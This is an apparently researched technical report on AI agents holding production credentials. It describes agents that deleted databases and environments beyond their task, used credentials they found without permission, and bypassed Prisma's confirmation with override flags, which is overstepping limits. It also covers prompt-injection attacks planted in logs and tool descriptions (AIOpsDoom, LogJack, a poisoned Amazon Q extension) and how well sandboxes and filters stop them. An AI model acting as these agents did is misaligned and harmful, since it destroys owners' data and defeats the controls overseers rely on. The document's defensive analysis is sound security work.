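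Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab partly contradicts him in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. This token covered the whole account, the broadest scope available, and Abdelwahab concedes that the creation page did not make the choice obvious. The narrower scopes might not have helped much, since Abdelwahab distinguishes the tokens by where they apply and not by which operations they allow. If the domains belonged to production, a token restricted to production could presumably still have deleted a production volume.

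The safeguards on the agent's side were written instructions. Crane quotes one that prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it covers git but not a hosting platform's API, and an instruction in a prompt cannot block a request. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours so that the user could undo it, but the API carried it out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

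Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. He calls this reply a written confession. The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of details the chatbot reported. Alvim (2026) argues in *Bad Vibes* that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking on a keyboard can, and that Crane is shifting the blame for his own decisions. Alvim has a point about the evidence, regardless of who is to blame. A model asked for its reasons writes new text based on the conversation so far, and a question that implies fault tends to produce an admission, whether or not it describes what led to the command. The deletion request and the place where the agent found the token are firmer evidence, and Railway's account agrees with Crane's on both.

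At first the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

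Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. The backups had looked unavailable because the old API operation deleted their entries along with the volume. Anyone who relies on Crane's post alone will therefore overstate the permanent loss, though the disruption that weekend was real.

### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who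 used them, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval for the changes, although they normally would.

Amazon publicly replied the next day that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

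The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption brief without giving a duration. The newspaper had already printed Amazon's remark that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In both accounts, Kiro made a destructive choice that the role it was using permitted. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and the extra permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a different repair.

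They disagree about which of these to call the cause. Amazon is right that any tool could have used the role. But an ordinary deployment script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it, whereas an agent can choose to delete one while it runs. The comparison that matters is how often agents and engineers using the same role choose a destructive repair. The Financial Times quotes Amazon as saying it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but the company gave no figures.

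Amazon and the newspaper disagree more sharply about a second incident. Three employees told the newspaper that Amazon Q Developer, an older assistant, had been involved in an earlier outage. In the article, Amazon attributes "both instances" to user error and says the second did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its own statement a day later, Amazon calls the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. This could mean that something went wrong but did not affect AWS customers. Some readers took it to mean that the event never happened, but that would contradict what Amazon had told the newspaper. The senior employee who spoke of two production outages may have been counting an outage of an internal system.

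In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting at which staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The report bears only indirectly on Cost Explorer. The meeting was for Amazon's retail technology leaders, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, and AWS, which runs Cost Explorer, is a separate part of the business.

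### The three cases compared

| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | AWS login that could delete the database and its snapshots | Railway token created for domains but valid for the whole account | Role with more permissions than expected |
| Mistaken belief | The destroy command would remove only duplicates | The token could only manage domains, and (in the agent's later text) the deletion would affect only staging | The role was narrower than it was, on Amazon's account |
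| Missing control | Deletion protection, independent backups, a human check of the plan | A token limited to its task, a delay or confirmation for deletions through the API | A second person's approval, a correctly configured role |
| Loss | Course platform down for about a day | Three months of data missing for more than 30 hours | One service in one region down for 13 hours, on the Financial Times's account |
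| Recovery | AWS restored a snapshot that the owner could not see | Old backup first, full data later from Railway | Service resumed |

DataTalks.Club and PocketOS got their data back because the provider still had a copy that the customer could not see. Neither owner had planned for this, and Grigorev writes that while he waited he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. The losses would have been worse if the owners had had only their own precautions to rely on.

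A sandbox around the agent's machine would have made little difference to the destroy command or, by either account of the incident, to Kiro's deletion if the agent could still reach AWS with the same login. PocketOS is a partial exception because the agent had to search for its token, and it probably would not have found one if it had been able to read only the files for its task.

### Two accidents in July 2026

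Two later accidents, both reported by the owners themselves, involved newer models and a less obvious kind of mistake. On 13 July the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. According to the *Production database servers* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Lemos reported that the agent ran the project's test suite, and the cleanup that followed emptied the users table with a command that also empties every table linked to it. The project's setting for the test database address contained the address of the live database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the agent said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

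On 28 July, a developer lost all 22 tables in a personal website's live database after connecting Claude Opus 5 to it. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of the developer's Reddit post. The agent was using a tool called Prisma to repair the database's schema, its structure of tables and fields. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema, and supplied the live database's address where the tool expected the address of a "shadow" database.

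A shadow database is a scratch copy in which Prisma replays the whole history of schema changes. Madden (2026), who leads the engineering team behind Prisma's open-source software, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes this database at the start of every run without asking. In this incident, Prisma then rebuilt the schema from an outdated set of changes, so two tables missing from that set disappeared altogether. The site also lost its user records, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild part of the site.

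In both July cases, the credential was a database address that included the login, and an address meant for a disposable database led to a real one. The wrong address was already in Lemos's project before the agent started, but in the other case Opus 5 supplied it itself. An engineer approving commands one at a time might well have allowed both, since one looked like a test run and the other like a comparison. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume might have been easier to catch because it contained the word "delete".

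### Whose error was it?

Grigorev blames himself, Crane blames Cursor and Railway, Alvim blames Crane, and Amazon blames whoever configured the role. Madden blames the tools. He points out that when Prisma stops a risky command because nobody is there to confirm it, the error message includes the flag that overrides the protection, and an agent trying to make the command succeed will use it. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database and no reset command. He also admits that no tool can stop a process that holds the production login from opening its own connection and running any command.

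These explanations are mostly compatible, since each accident needed several things to go wrong together. But Amazon's suggestion that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence is harder to accept as a general rule. According to Hyrax (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the model's safety tests, describes a test in which a user asked the agent, Sol, to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol did not find them where it looked, and deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. In another test it found credentials in a hidden local cache and used them without permission, much as the agent at PocketOS did with the domain token. The card attributes such behavior to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, and reports that Sol goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. An owner therefore can't assume that the next model will be more careful than the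 last.

However, the owner's share of the blame is the useful part for an engineer deciding what to change. Grigorev could not have made Claude Code more careful that night, but he could have turned on deletion protection beforehand. PocketOS could likewise have changed its token, and Amazon its role. Any of these changes would have worked whatever the agent did, and would also have protected against a tired engineer's mistakes.

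### How often does this happen?

The three publicised cases show that such accidents happen and how they unfold, but not how often, because harmless sessions go uncounted and many accidents probably do too. These three became public because an owner was willing to describe an embarrassing failure or because employees talked to a newspaper. At many organizations, neither would happen.

The most detailed count comes from Cyera, a security vendor that sells a product called Agent Guardian. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases they considered relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an autonomous system did harm with no outside attacker.

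The report counts 188 incidents, but its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which makes 218. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the report doesn't say so. It also covers much more than infrastructure credentials, including stalled robotaxis, trading agents that lost money and a wiped Windows drive. The group closest to this subject, deletion and code destruction, has 65 cases, and even that includes files on personal machines. The individual entries aren't always reliable either. For example, the report states that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had announced a full recovery a month earlier.

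Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December. They plausibly link the rise to the spread of coding agents, but more use would produce more accidents even if each session had become safer. Press interest probably grew as well, and a story like Crane's encourages others to come forward. Halamish and Tokarev also think most incidents never become public, and they may be right, but a vendor has a commercial reason to say so.

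These figures do not give a risk per session. The 188 cases would mean a risk of about one in 5,300 if they came from a million agent sessions, or about one in 530,000 if they came from a hundred million. The report's total of 7,246 cannot be used as the number of sessions because it counts records of things that went wrong.

Surveys don't depend on publicity, but they have a similar gap. TechIntelPro reports that 65% of organizations in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had experienced an incident with an AI agent. The survey drew 418 responses in January 2026, and Token Security, which commissioned it, sells security for agents. An organization with one minor incident counts the same in that percentage as one with fifty serious incidents. Every deletion on a hosting platform passes through the platform's API, but the platform can't count agents' deletions separately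 if it can't tell an agent's calls from a script's. Railway's API, for example, treated the request that deleted PocketOS's database like any other request with a valid token.

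## How can an outsider turn the agent's credentials against their owner?

An outsider can misuse a production credential without stealing it by influencing an agent that already holds it. Grigorev's agent deleted a course platform after an outdated state file misled it. An attacker can mislead an agent deliberately by planting text where the agent will read it or by tampering with the software around it.

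### Strangers' text in error logs

When a program fails, its log usually records the input that caused the failure, because engineers need it to find the fault. On a public website, anyone can send that input without an account or a password. A request for a page that doesn't exist leaves the requested address in the log, often with the "user agent", a line of text meant to identify the browser, though the sender can set it to anything. A failed login leaves the attempted username.

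An attacker can also plant text in cloud audit logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that clients choose the object names, parameters and user agent in their requests. The provider should record these strings exactly, but doing so passes any text an attacker puts in them to every program that reads the log.

An engineer who finds an odd instruction in a log is unlikely to obey it, but an agent might, and it may have permission to carry it out. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an attacker who controls one program in a payments namespace and writes a log line telling any agent to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. RBAC would reject that request from the attacker but allow it from an agent with broad permissions, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

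An agent without tools cannot make such a change, but planted text can still mislead the engineer who reads its summary. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini synthetic security logs and asked it to classify events, summarize them or recommend a response. An order to ignore earlier instructions never got the model to label an attack harmless. A forged note from an administrator did so in 68% of cases, and a fake end-of-log marker followed by a reassuring verdict corrupted 96% of the summaries. Across all attacks and tasks, the injections worked 26.6% of the time with a bare prompt and 11.8% of the time with the strongest defense, which limited the model to fixed answers. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, so current models may do better.

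### AIOpsDoom and the false remedy

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes AIOpsDoom, an automated attack on agents that can also act. AIOps is short for AI for IT operations. The attacker starts with no login and knows only what anyone can see of the target from outside.

The attacker first scans the public site to learn which software it runs, and picks a harmful change that would open a way in. AIOpsDoom then looks for every place where the site accepts input and sends malformed requests containing the planted text. The resulting errors carry that text into the telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces that engineers use to monitor a system). On one test application, 120 requests left planted text in 29 telemetry records. A flood of errors also tends to set off an alert, which starts the agent. When the agent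 reads the planted text in the telemetry, it proposes or makes the harmful change, which the attacker can exploit.

The planted text offers an explanation of the errors and a fix that seems to follow from it, rather than telling the agent to abandon its task. In one example, the text attributes the errors to a web server that doesn't support the site's current encryption settings, and recommends adding a software repository, which would belong to the attacker, and upgrading from it. Since the agent's job is to find a cause and a fix, the text looks like the answer it was searching for. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking normally means an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its objective without doing the intended job, but here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

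The team tested AIOpsDoom on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents. They combined each application with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful remedies. The remedies were to add a malicious software repository, to downgrade a service to a version with known flaws, and to weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

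On average, 90% of the attacks succeeded. (The paper's failure counts for each application add up to 20, which would make the rate 89%.) The rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on the hotel system, where the attacker could insert text only into request addresses, whose encoding garbled it. The most resistant pairing was GPT-4.1 with Flash, an agent design that adds supervision of the workflow, but 82.2% of the attacks on it still succeeded. When this pairing ran on a schedule instead of in response to an alert, 11 of 15 attacks succeeded.

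A trial counted as a success if the agent's remedy matched the attacker's aim. A second model judged this, and the team found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. If an engineer has to approve each fix, the attacker must also convince the engineer. The agents made that easier because they often added true details to the planted explanation, such as the exact version of the web server, which an engineer could check and find correct.

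The team tried ten cruder injections with familiar openings, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, on the application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in just over half the runs the agent recognized the text as malicious. Detectors designed to catch familiar injections missed most or all of AIOpsDoom's false remedies. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel, a detector from academic researchers, caught 15%.

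Both models are old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and OpenAI has since released several generations, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved in the July accident. The newer of the two did better, with attacks succeeding in 84% of trials against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. The 90% success rate therefore describes unprepared agents of about 2025. However, the attacker's way in depends on how applications write logs, which a new model doesn't change.

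### AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defense, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Before deployment, the defender sends harmless requests containing a unique marker to every part of the application that accepts input, then searches the telemetry for the marker. An attacker could plant text wherever the marker appears. For each record that contains it, a model writes a template that separates the outsider's text from the rest, and the defender should check the templates by hand. When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label. For example, it replaces a username, whatever its length or content, with a label like `User#12`. The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors.

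With AIOpsShield in place, none of the earlier attacks succeeded. The team also ran the Flash agent three times on each of twelve ordinary repair and diagnosis tasks, with no attacker. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the defense and 17 with it.

That comparison offers limited reassurance because all twelve tasks involved either a misconfigured network port or a missing database user, and neither problem is caused by what a visitor typed. If a malformed product number crashes the checkout page, the number is the clue, and AIOpsShield would hide it from the agent. Human engineers can still read the original log, but the diagnosis would take longer.

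AIOpsShield can miss an attacker's text if the defender overlooks an input during preparation, or if a later release of the application adds an error message that no template covers. Some logs also have too little structure for templates. AIOpsShield covers only text that visitors send to the application, and Pasquini and colleagues say it can't stop an attacker who poisons another source the agent reads or installs a malicious tool. Still, a team that knows its own application has an advantage, because it can list the inputs from the source code while the attacker has to guess them.

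### LogJack and its controls

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models from seven providers in April 2026 on 42 texts in the form of application logs, error reports, build output and audit events. Of these, 32 contain a planted command and 10 are harmless texts included for comparison. In a typical text with a planted command, a permission error comes with a "resolution" that cites an invented procedure number and gives a command to attach a powerful policy to a production role. An agent that runs the command gives its own credential or another one more permissions.

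Each model had tools for reading the logs and running cloud and shell commands. The test program intercepted the commands, so none of them ran. Five trials per text gave 160 attack trials and 50 harmless trials for each model and prompt. The table shows the results when the prompt said that the model could investigate and fix issues.

| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command, attack logs | Ran any dangerous command, harmless logs |
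|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (last column) than on attack logs (middle column), so the 15.6% is not by itself evidence that the attacks worked. In 14 of the 25 attack trials where it ran a dangerous command, it ran exactly the planted one, which can hardly be a coincidence. The other 11 may just be its normal behavior. Some of the harmless texts are reports of resolved incidents that list the commands an engineer used, and a model that reruns them is making a mistake that no attacker caused.

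Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the reverse pattern. It never ran a planted command exactly as written, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 harmless trials. Shah attributes this to the influence of the planted text. That may be right, but the attack logs also describe different faults from the harmless logs, and a log about missing permissions could lead a model to change permissions even if nobody had tampered with it. The 0% rate for planted commands is also uncertain, because the test program ended the conversation after the first dangerous command, and Sonnet might have gone on to run the planted one.

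Sonnet identified the injection in 72% of the attack trials and Opus in 80%, but recognizing an attack did not always prevent harm. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a command suspicious, removed the web address it would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. An attack's disguise also affected whether it worked. GPT-4o resisted a text marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five trials but obeyed one with an invented procedure number in all five.

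Shah then added an instruction to report findings and not execute any fixes. Exact execution fell to 30.0% for Llama, 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and below 1% for the rest, and no model ran a dangerous command on harmless logs. This is an easy precaution for an agent that only needs to diagnose problems, but it is unsuitable for one that is supposed to make repairs.

Of the commercial filters, Azure's Prompt Shield caught only the most obvious of the 32 attack texts, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier caught one and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool output, so Shah gives it no score. The filters detected the same commands outside a log, which suggests that the surrounding timestamps, service names and error codes made the text look routine.

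Shah acknowledges most of LogJack's limits. One person wrote the attack texts and graded their difficulty, and the test used unvalidated pattern matching to identify dangerous commands. The models could run any command, which many production agents can't. Shah's margins of error treat the 160 trials as independent, but they are five repeats of each of 32 texts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The test is good evidence that models differ greatly and that log formatting defeats these filters, but weaker evidence for any one model's exact rate.

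### Tampering with the agent's own software

An attacker may reach the agent through its software rather than its logs. In July 2025 someone planted a destructive prompt in Amazon Q Developer's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration had the wrong scope. The attacker used the token to add code to the public repository, and the release process automatically shipped that code in version 1.84.0. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the prompt instructed the agent to "clean" the system by deleting local files, S3 buckets, virtual machines and IAM users.

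The code reached customers but did no damage. It started whenever the extension did, but a syntax error kept it from taking effect, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, a copy of the public vulnerability record. AWS withdrew the version and revoked the token. Without the error, the prompt would have run on engineers' machines with whatever cloud logins they had there, without the attacker needing to see those logins.

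Shah's paper cites a different bulletin for this incident. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) covers flaws that let text in a malicious file steer the two agents. Amazon Q could run search commands such as `find` and `grep` without asking the user, and could leak data through `ping` or `dig`, which send harmless-looking address lookups off the machine. AWS responded by making the agents ask for confirmation first.

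In August 2025 attackers published altered versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. The malware in them looked for AI command-line tools on the victim's machine, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It started these tools with their approval prompts switched off and told them to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets. The agents gave the malware no extra access, since it already ran with the user's permissions, but they saved the attackers from having to write a search program.

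An outsider can also attack more subtly through tool descriptions, which the tool server supplies and the agent has to follow. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for testing agents against attacks, includes cases in which a compromised server adds misleading text to a tool's description while the tool still works normally. Podala Narasimha describes a server that an organization approved months earlier. The server's owner changes the description so that the agent reads a configuration secret and passes it as a parameter to the server's own tool. The call goes to an approved server, so a rule that checks only the destination will allow it.

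A harness can detect such a change by storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of every approved description and checking it against the current description at each start. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes this among the checks that need no model (Deep Shah of Google, not LogJack's Harsh Shah). A hash can't help if the description was already malicious when somebody approved it.

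### Is the model a security boundary?

Many security engineers hold that a model is not a security boundary, meaning that an owner should never rely on the model's refusal alone to keep an attacker out. Podala Narasimha turns this into a design rule that every threat must have at least one main control operating outside the agent's process. *PocketAgents* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that investigate intrusions. A manifest file outside the model lists what the agent may observe and request, and a separate program checks the agent's report against it before anything happens. A planted log line could still lead the agent to a wrong conclusion, but any damage would be limited to what the manifest allows. Neither work has tested this against real injections.

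The case for trusting models more has become stronger in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was hardly better than GPT-5.5. For agents that operate a web browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" when Claude Code adds detection probes and its automatic command review to the model's resistance.

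These figures come from the vendor, though an outside firm designed one of the tests. Cherny's claim covers several defenses together, so it doesn't show what the model can do alone. In one evaluation without safeguards, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 3.70% against Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8. None of these tests is LogJack, so it is only a reasonable guess that Opus 5 would also do better on planted log lines.

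A low rate per attempt matters less if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 3.0% after 15 attempts, somewhat above the measured 2.0%, and 86% after a thousand. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one wording tends to resist similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt on that older model and 63% after a hundred. That is below the 99% that independent attempts would give, but the rate still rose with more attempts. If an agent reads public error logs, each attempt takes only one web request,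 and the attacker can trigger the alert that prompts the agent to read them.

A model's resistance can also change without the owner noticing. In the evaluation without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, which did better than Opus 5, and 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, so owners can't infer resistance from general ability. Anthropic's card also describes classifiers that route some requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. If this happens mid-investigation, the agent presumably has the older model's resistance for that step.

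TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concludes that GPT-5.6 resists direct injection better, but that security against planted text still depends on the permissions and controls around the model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Controls outside the model determine whether an action is permitted, but a permitted action can still be a bad idea. An agent that repairs services may need permission to change their versions, and the Kubernetes API server cannot easily distinguish a sensible downgrade from one that an attacker suggested. A policy check can refuse versions with known flaws or unapproved repositories, but only if someone has written that rule in advance. Where no rule applies, only the judgment of the model or an engineer can prevent the planted text from causing the change,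 so better training is most valuable in these cases.

A better-trained model lowers $p(a)$, the probability of a harmful action in the earlier formula for expected loss, but does not change the agent's total reach. If that reach does not include scaling the checkout service in Podala Narasimha's example, the service is safe from this agent whichever model is running.

Gaps in the research are another reason to be careful about letting agents make changes. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on agents for network and IT operations and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act without supervision. A team that lets an agent write to production because the model scored well on an injection test is relying on the agent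 for the kind of work researchers have tested least.

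## What does a sandbox stop, and what passes through it?

A sandbox confines a process, but even with stronger isolation, a permitted request with a valid credential still takes effect on the server that receives it.

Suppose an agent runs in its own virtual machine, with none of the engineer's files on it. The network rules block every destination except `rds.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com`, the address of AWS's database service in Frankfurt. Somebody has given the agent temporary credentials for an IAM role that can delete databases, and the agent runs this command:

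```
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-prod --skip-final-snapshot
```

The AWS tool writes a request and signs it with the secret key, which the sandbox allows because it is ordinary computation. The tool then opens an encrypted connection. The network filter forwards the traffic because the hostname is on its list, but it can't detect that the encrypted request is a deletion. AWS checks the signature, looks up the role's permissions and starts deleting the database on its own hardware. Nothing has escaped from the virtual machine, but destroying the machine even a second later won't bring the database back.

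In the notation for total reach, a sandbox can shrink $C_0$, the set of credentials the agent starts with, by hiding files. It can also remove actions from $A_N$ by blocking the agent's access to the servers that would perform them. But if a credential $c$ is inside the sandbox and its server is reachable, $P(c)$ stays the same.

### What the isolation methods share with the host

A program makes system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, connect to the network and start new processes. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel and file system a confined program can access.

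Sandboxes that rely on operating-system rules share the most with the host machine. With Seatbelt on macOS, or bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, a command runs on the engineer's kernel and usually under the engineer's account. The rules limit which paths the command can open, which connections it can make and, with seccomp, which system calls it can use.

An ordinary container has its own file system and its own view of running processes, but it shares the host's kernel. Podala Narasimha points out that a single flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This second kernel handles the container's system calls, so a hostile program can reach much less of the host's kernel. However, programs that make many system calls run more slowly.

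Kata Containers and Firecracker go further by running each sandbox in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly and reliably several systems create sandboxes. Sandman is a service that Amazon runs on EKS to train coding models, and it created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. Training isn't infrastructure work, but the sandboxes start in the same way. When the team created sandboxes one at a time, the median time was 1.45 to 2.46 seconds for three systems that create Kubernetes pods. A fourth system, CubeSandbox, restores a saved snapshot of a virtual machine and took 0.08 seconds for a somewhat smaller sandbox, so virtual machines can start quickly. When the team requested 10,000 sandboxes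 at once, Sandman delivered them all and CubeSandbox delivered 7,740, though Yan and colleagues say they may have set up CubeSandbox badly.

Downloading the container image took longer than starting the container. With large software-engineering images, the median creation time was 17.4 seconds if the node had to download the image and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy. A warm pool, which keeps unused sandboxes running in advance, cut the average wait in one experiment from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. But with a long idle timeout, it also raised reserved processor time to 2.46 times the original amount. An agent that investigates a few incidents a day probably doesn't need a warm pool.

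In the training runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes were idle for 74–91% of their lifetime while the model chose its next action, but they kept their reserved processor and memory. Yan and colleagues did not measure gVisor's overhead, and Podala Narasimha reports no overhead figures either.

Amazon's team chose ordinary containers for Sandman, and model-written code runs as root inside them without a seccomp profile. Virtual machines would have required either bare-metal servers or nested virtualization, and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outgoing traffic. Yan and colleagues say they don't claim to protect against a malicious program sharing the node. An engineer with production credentials on the same nodes should want stronger isolation.

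### Coding agents on a laptop

Claude Code and Codex both enforce their sandboxes with operating-system rules. In the Codex command-line tool, the sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write only to the workspace (the project and temporary directories) and have no network access. Codex asks for approval before it runs a command that needs more access. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation.

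| | Claude Code | Codex command-line tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Files that sandboxed commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Files they can write | Working and temporary directories | Workspace, including temporary directories |
| Network | No host until the user, a classifier or a setting allows it | Off |

By default, OpenAI writes, Codex can read files "almost anywhere", and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the kubeconfig in `~/.kube` and the keys in `~/.aws` stay readable in both. The network rules may prevent a command from using what it reads. But if the command prints a kubeconfig, the harness, which runs outside the sandbox, sends the tokens to the model provider with the rest of the output.

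The engineer has to close these directories. In Claude Code's settings, that could look like this:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.kube", "~/.aws", "~/.ssh"]
    }
  }
}
```

Without `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, as native Windows is. The `denyRead` list covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files follows permission rules instead, so the engineer should also deny the same paths in those rules. Tokens in environment variables need a separate entry, which removes the named variables before each command runs.

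A list of forbidden paths fails if the engineer forgets one, such as a state file in another project. Blocking everything and then allowing what the task needs is safer. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that can limit commands to the project and the system files that common tools require. The profiles can also block access to every `.env` file inside the project. Claude Code has a setting that blocks reads of home directories outside the project.

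Infrastructure tools work poorly in these sandboxes. Anthropic warns that `gcloud` and `terraform` may fail to verify encrypted connections inside the macOS sandbox, and suggests running them outside it, with the engineer's full access and stored logins. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox. An engineer who runs these tools outside confines the agent's text searches and test runs, but not the commands that can destroy a cluster. Claude Code still applies its permission rules to these commands, so the engineer or a classifier may review a `terraform destroy` before it runs.

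Claude Code sends sandboxed traffic through a proxy, but most database drivers ignore the proxy and so can't connect, even to an allowed host. The Prisma command that wiped a website's 22 tables in July would probably have failed in this sandbox. But the website's owner had connected the agent to the database to repair it, and would then have had to let the command run outside the sandbox.

When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. If the classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow this, the agent's confinement again depends on a model's judgment. The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting above can block these retries.

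Both companies also leave some programs outside the sandbox, including tool servers on the engineer's machine, so the agent can still act through any credential those servers hold.

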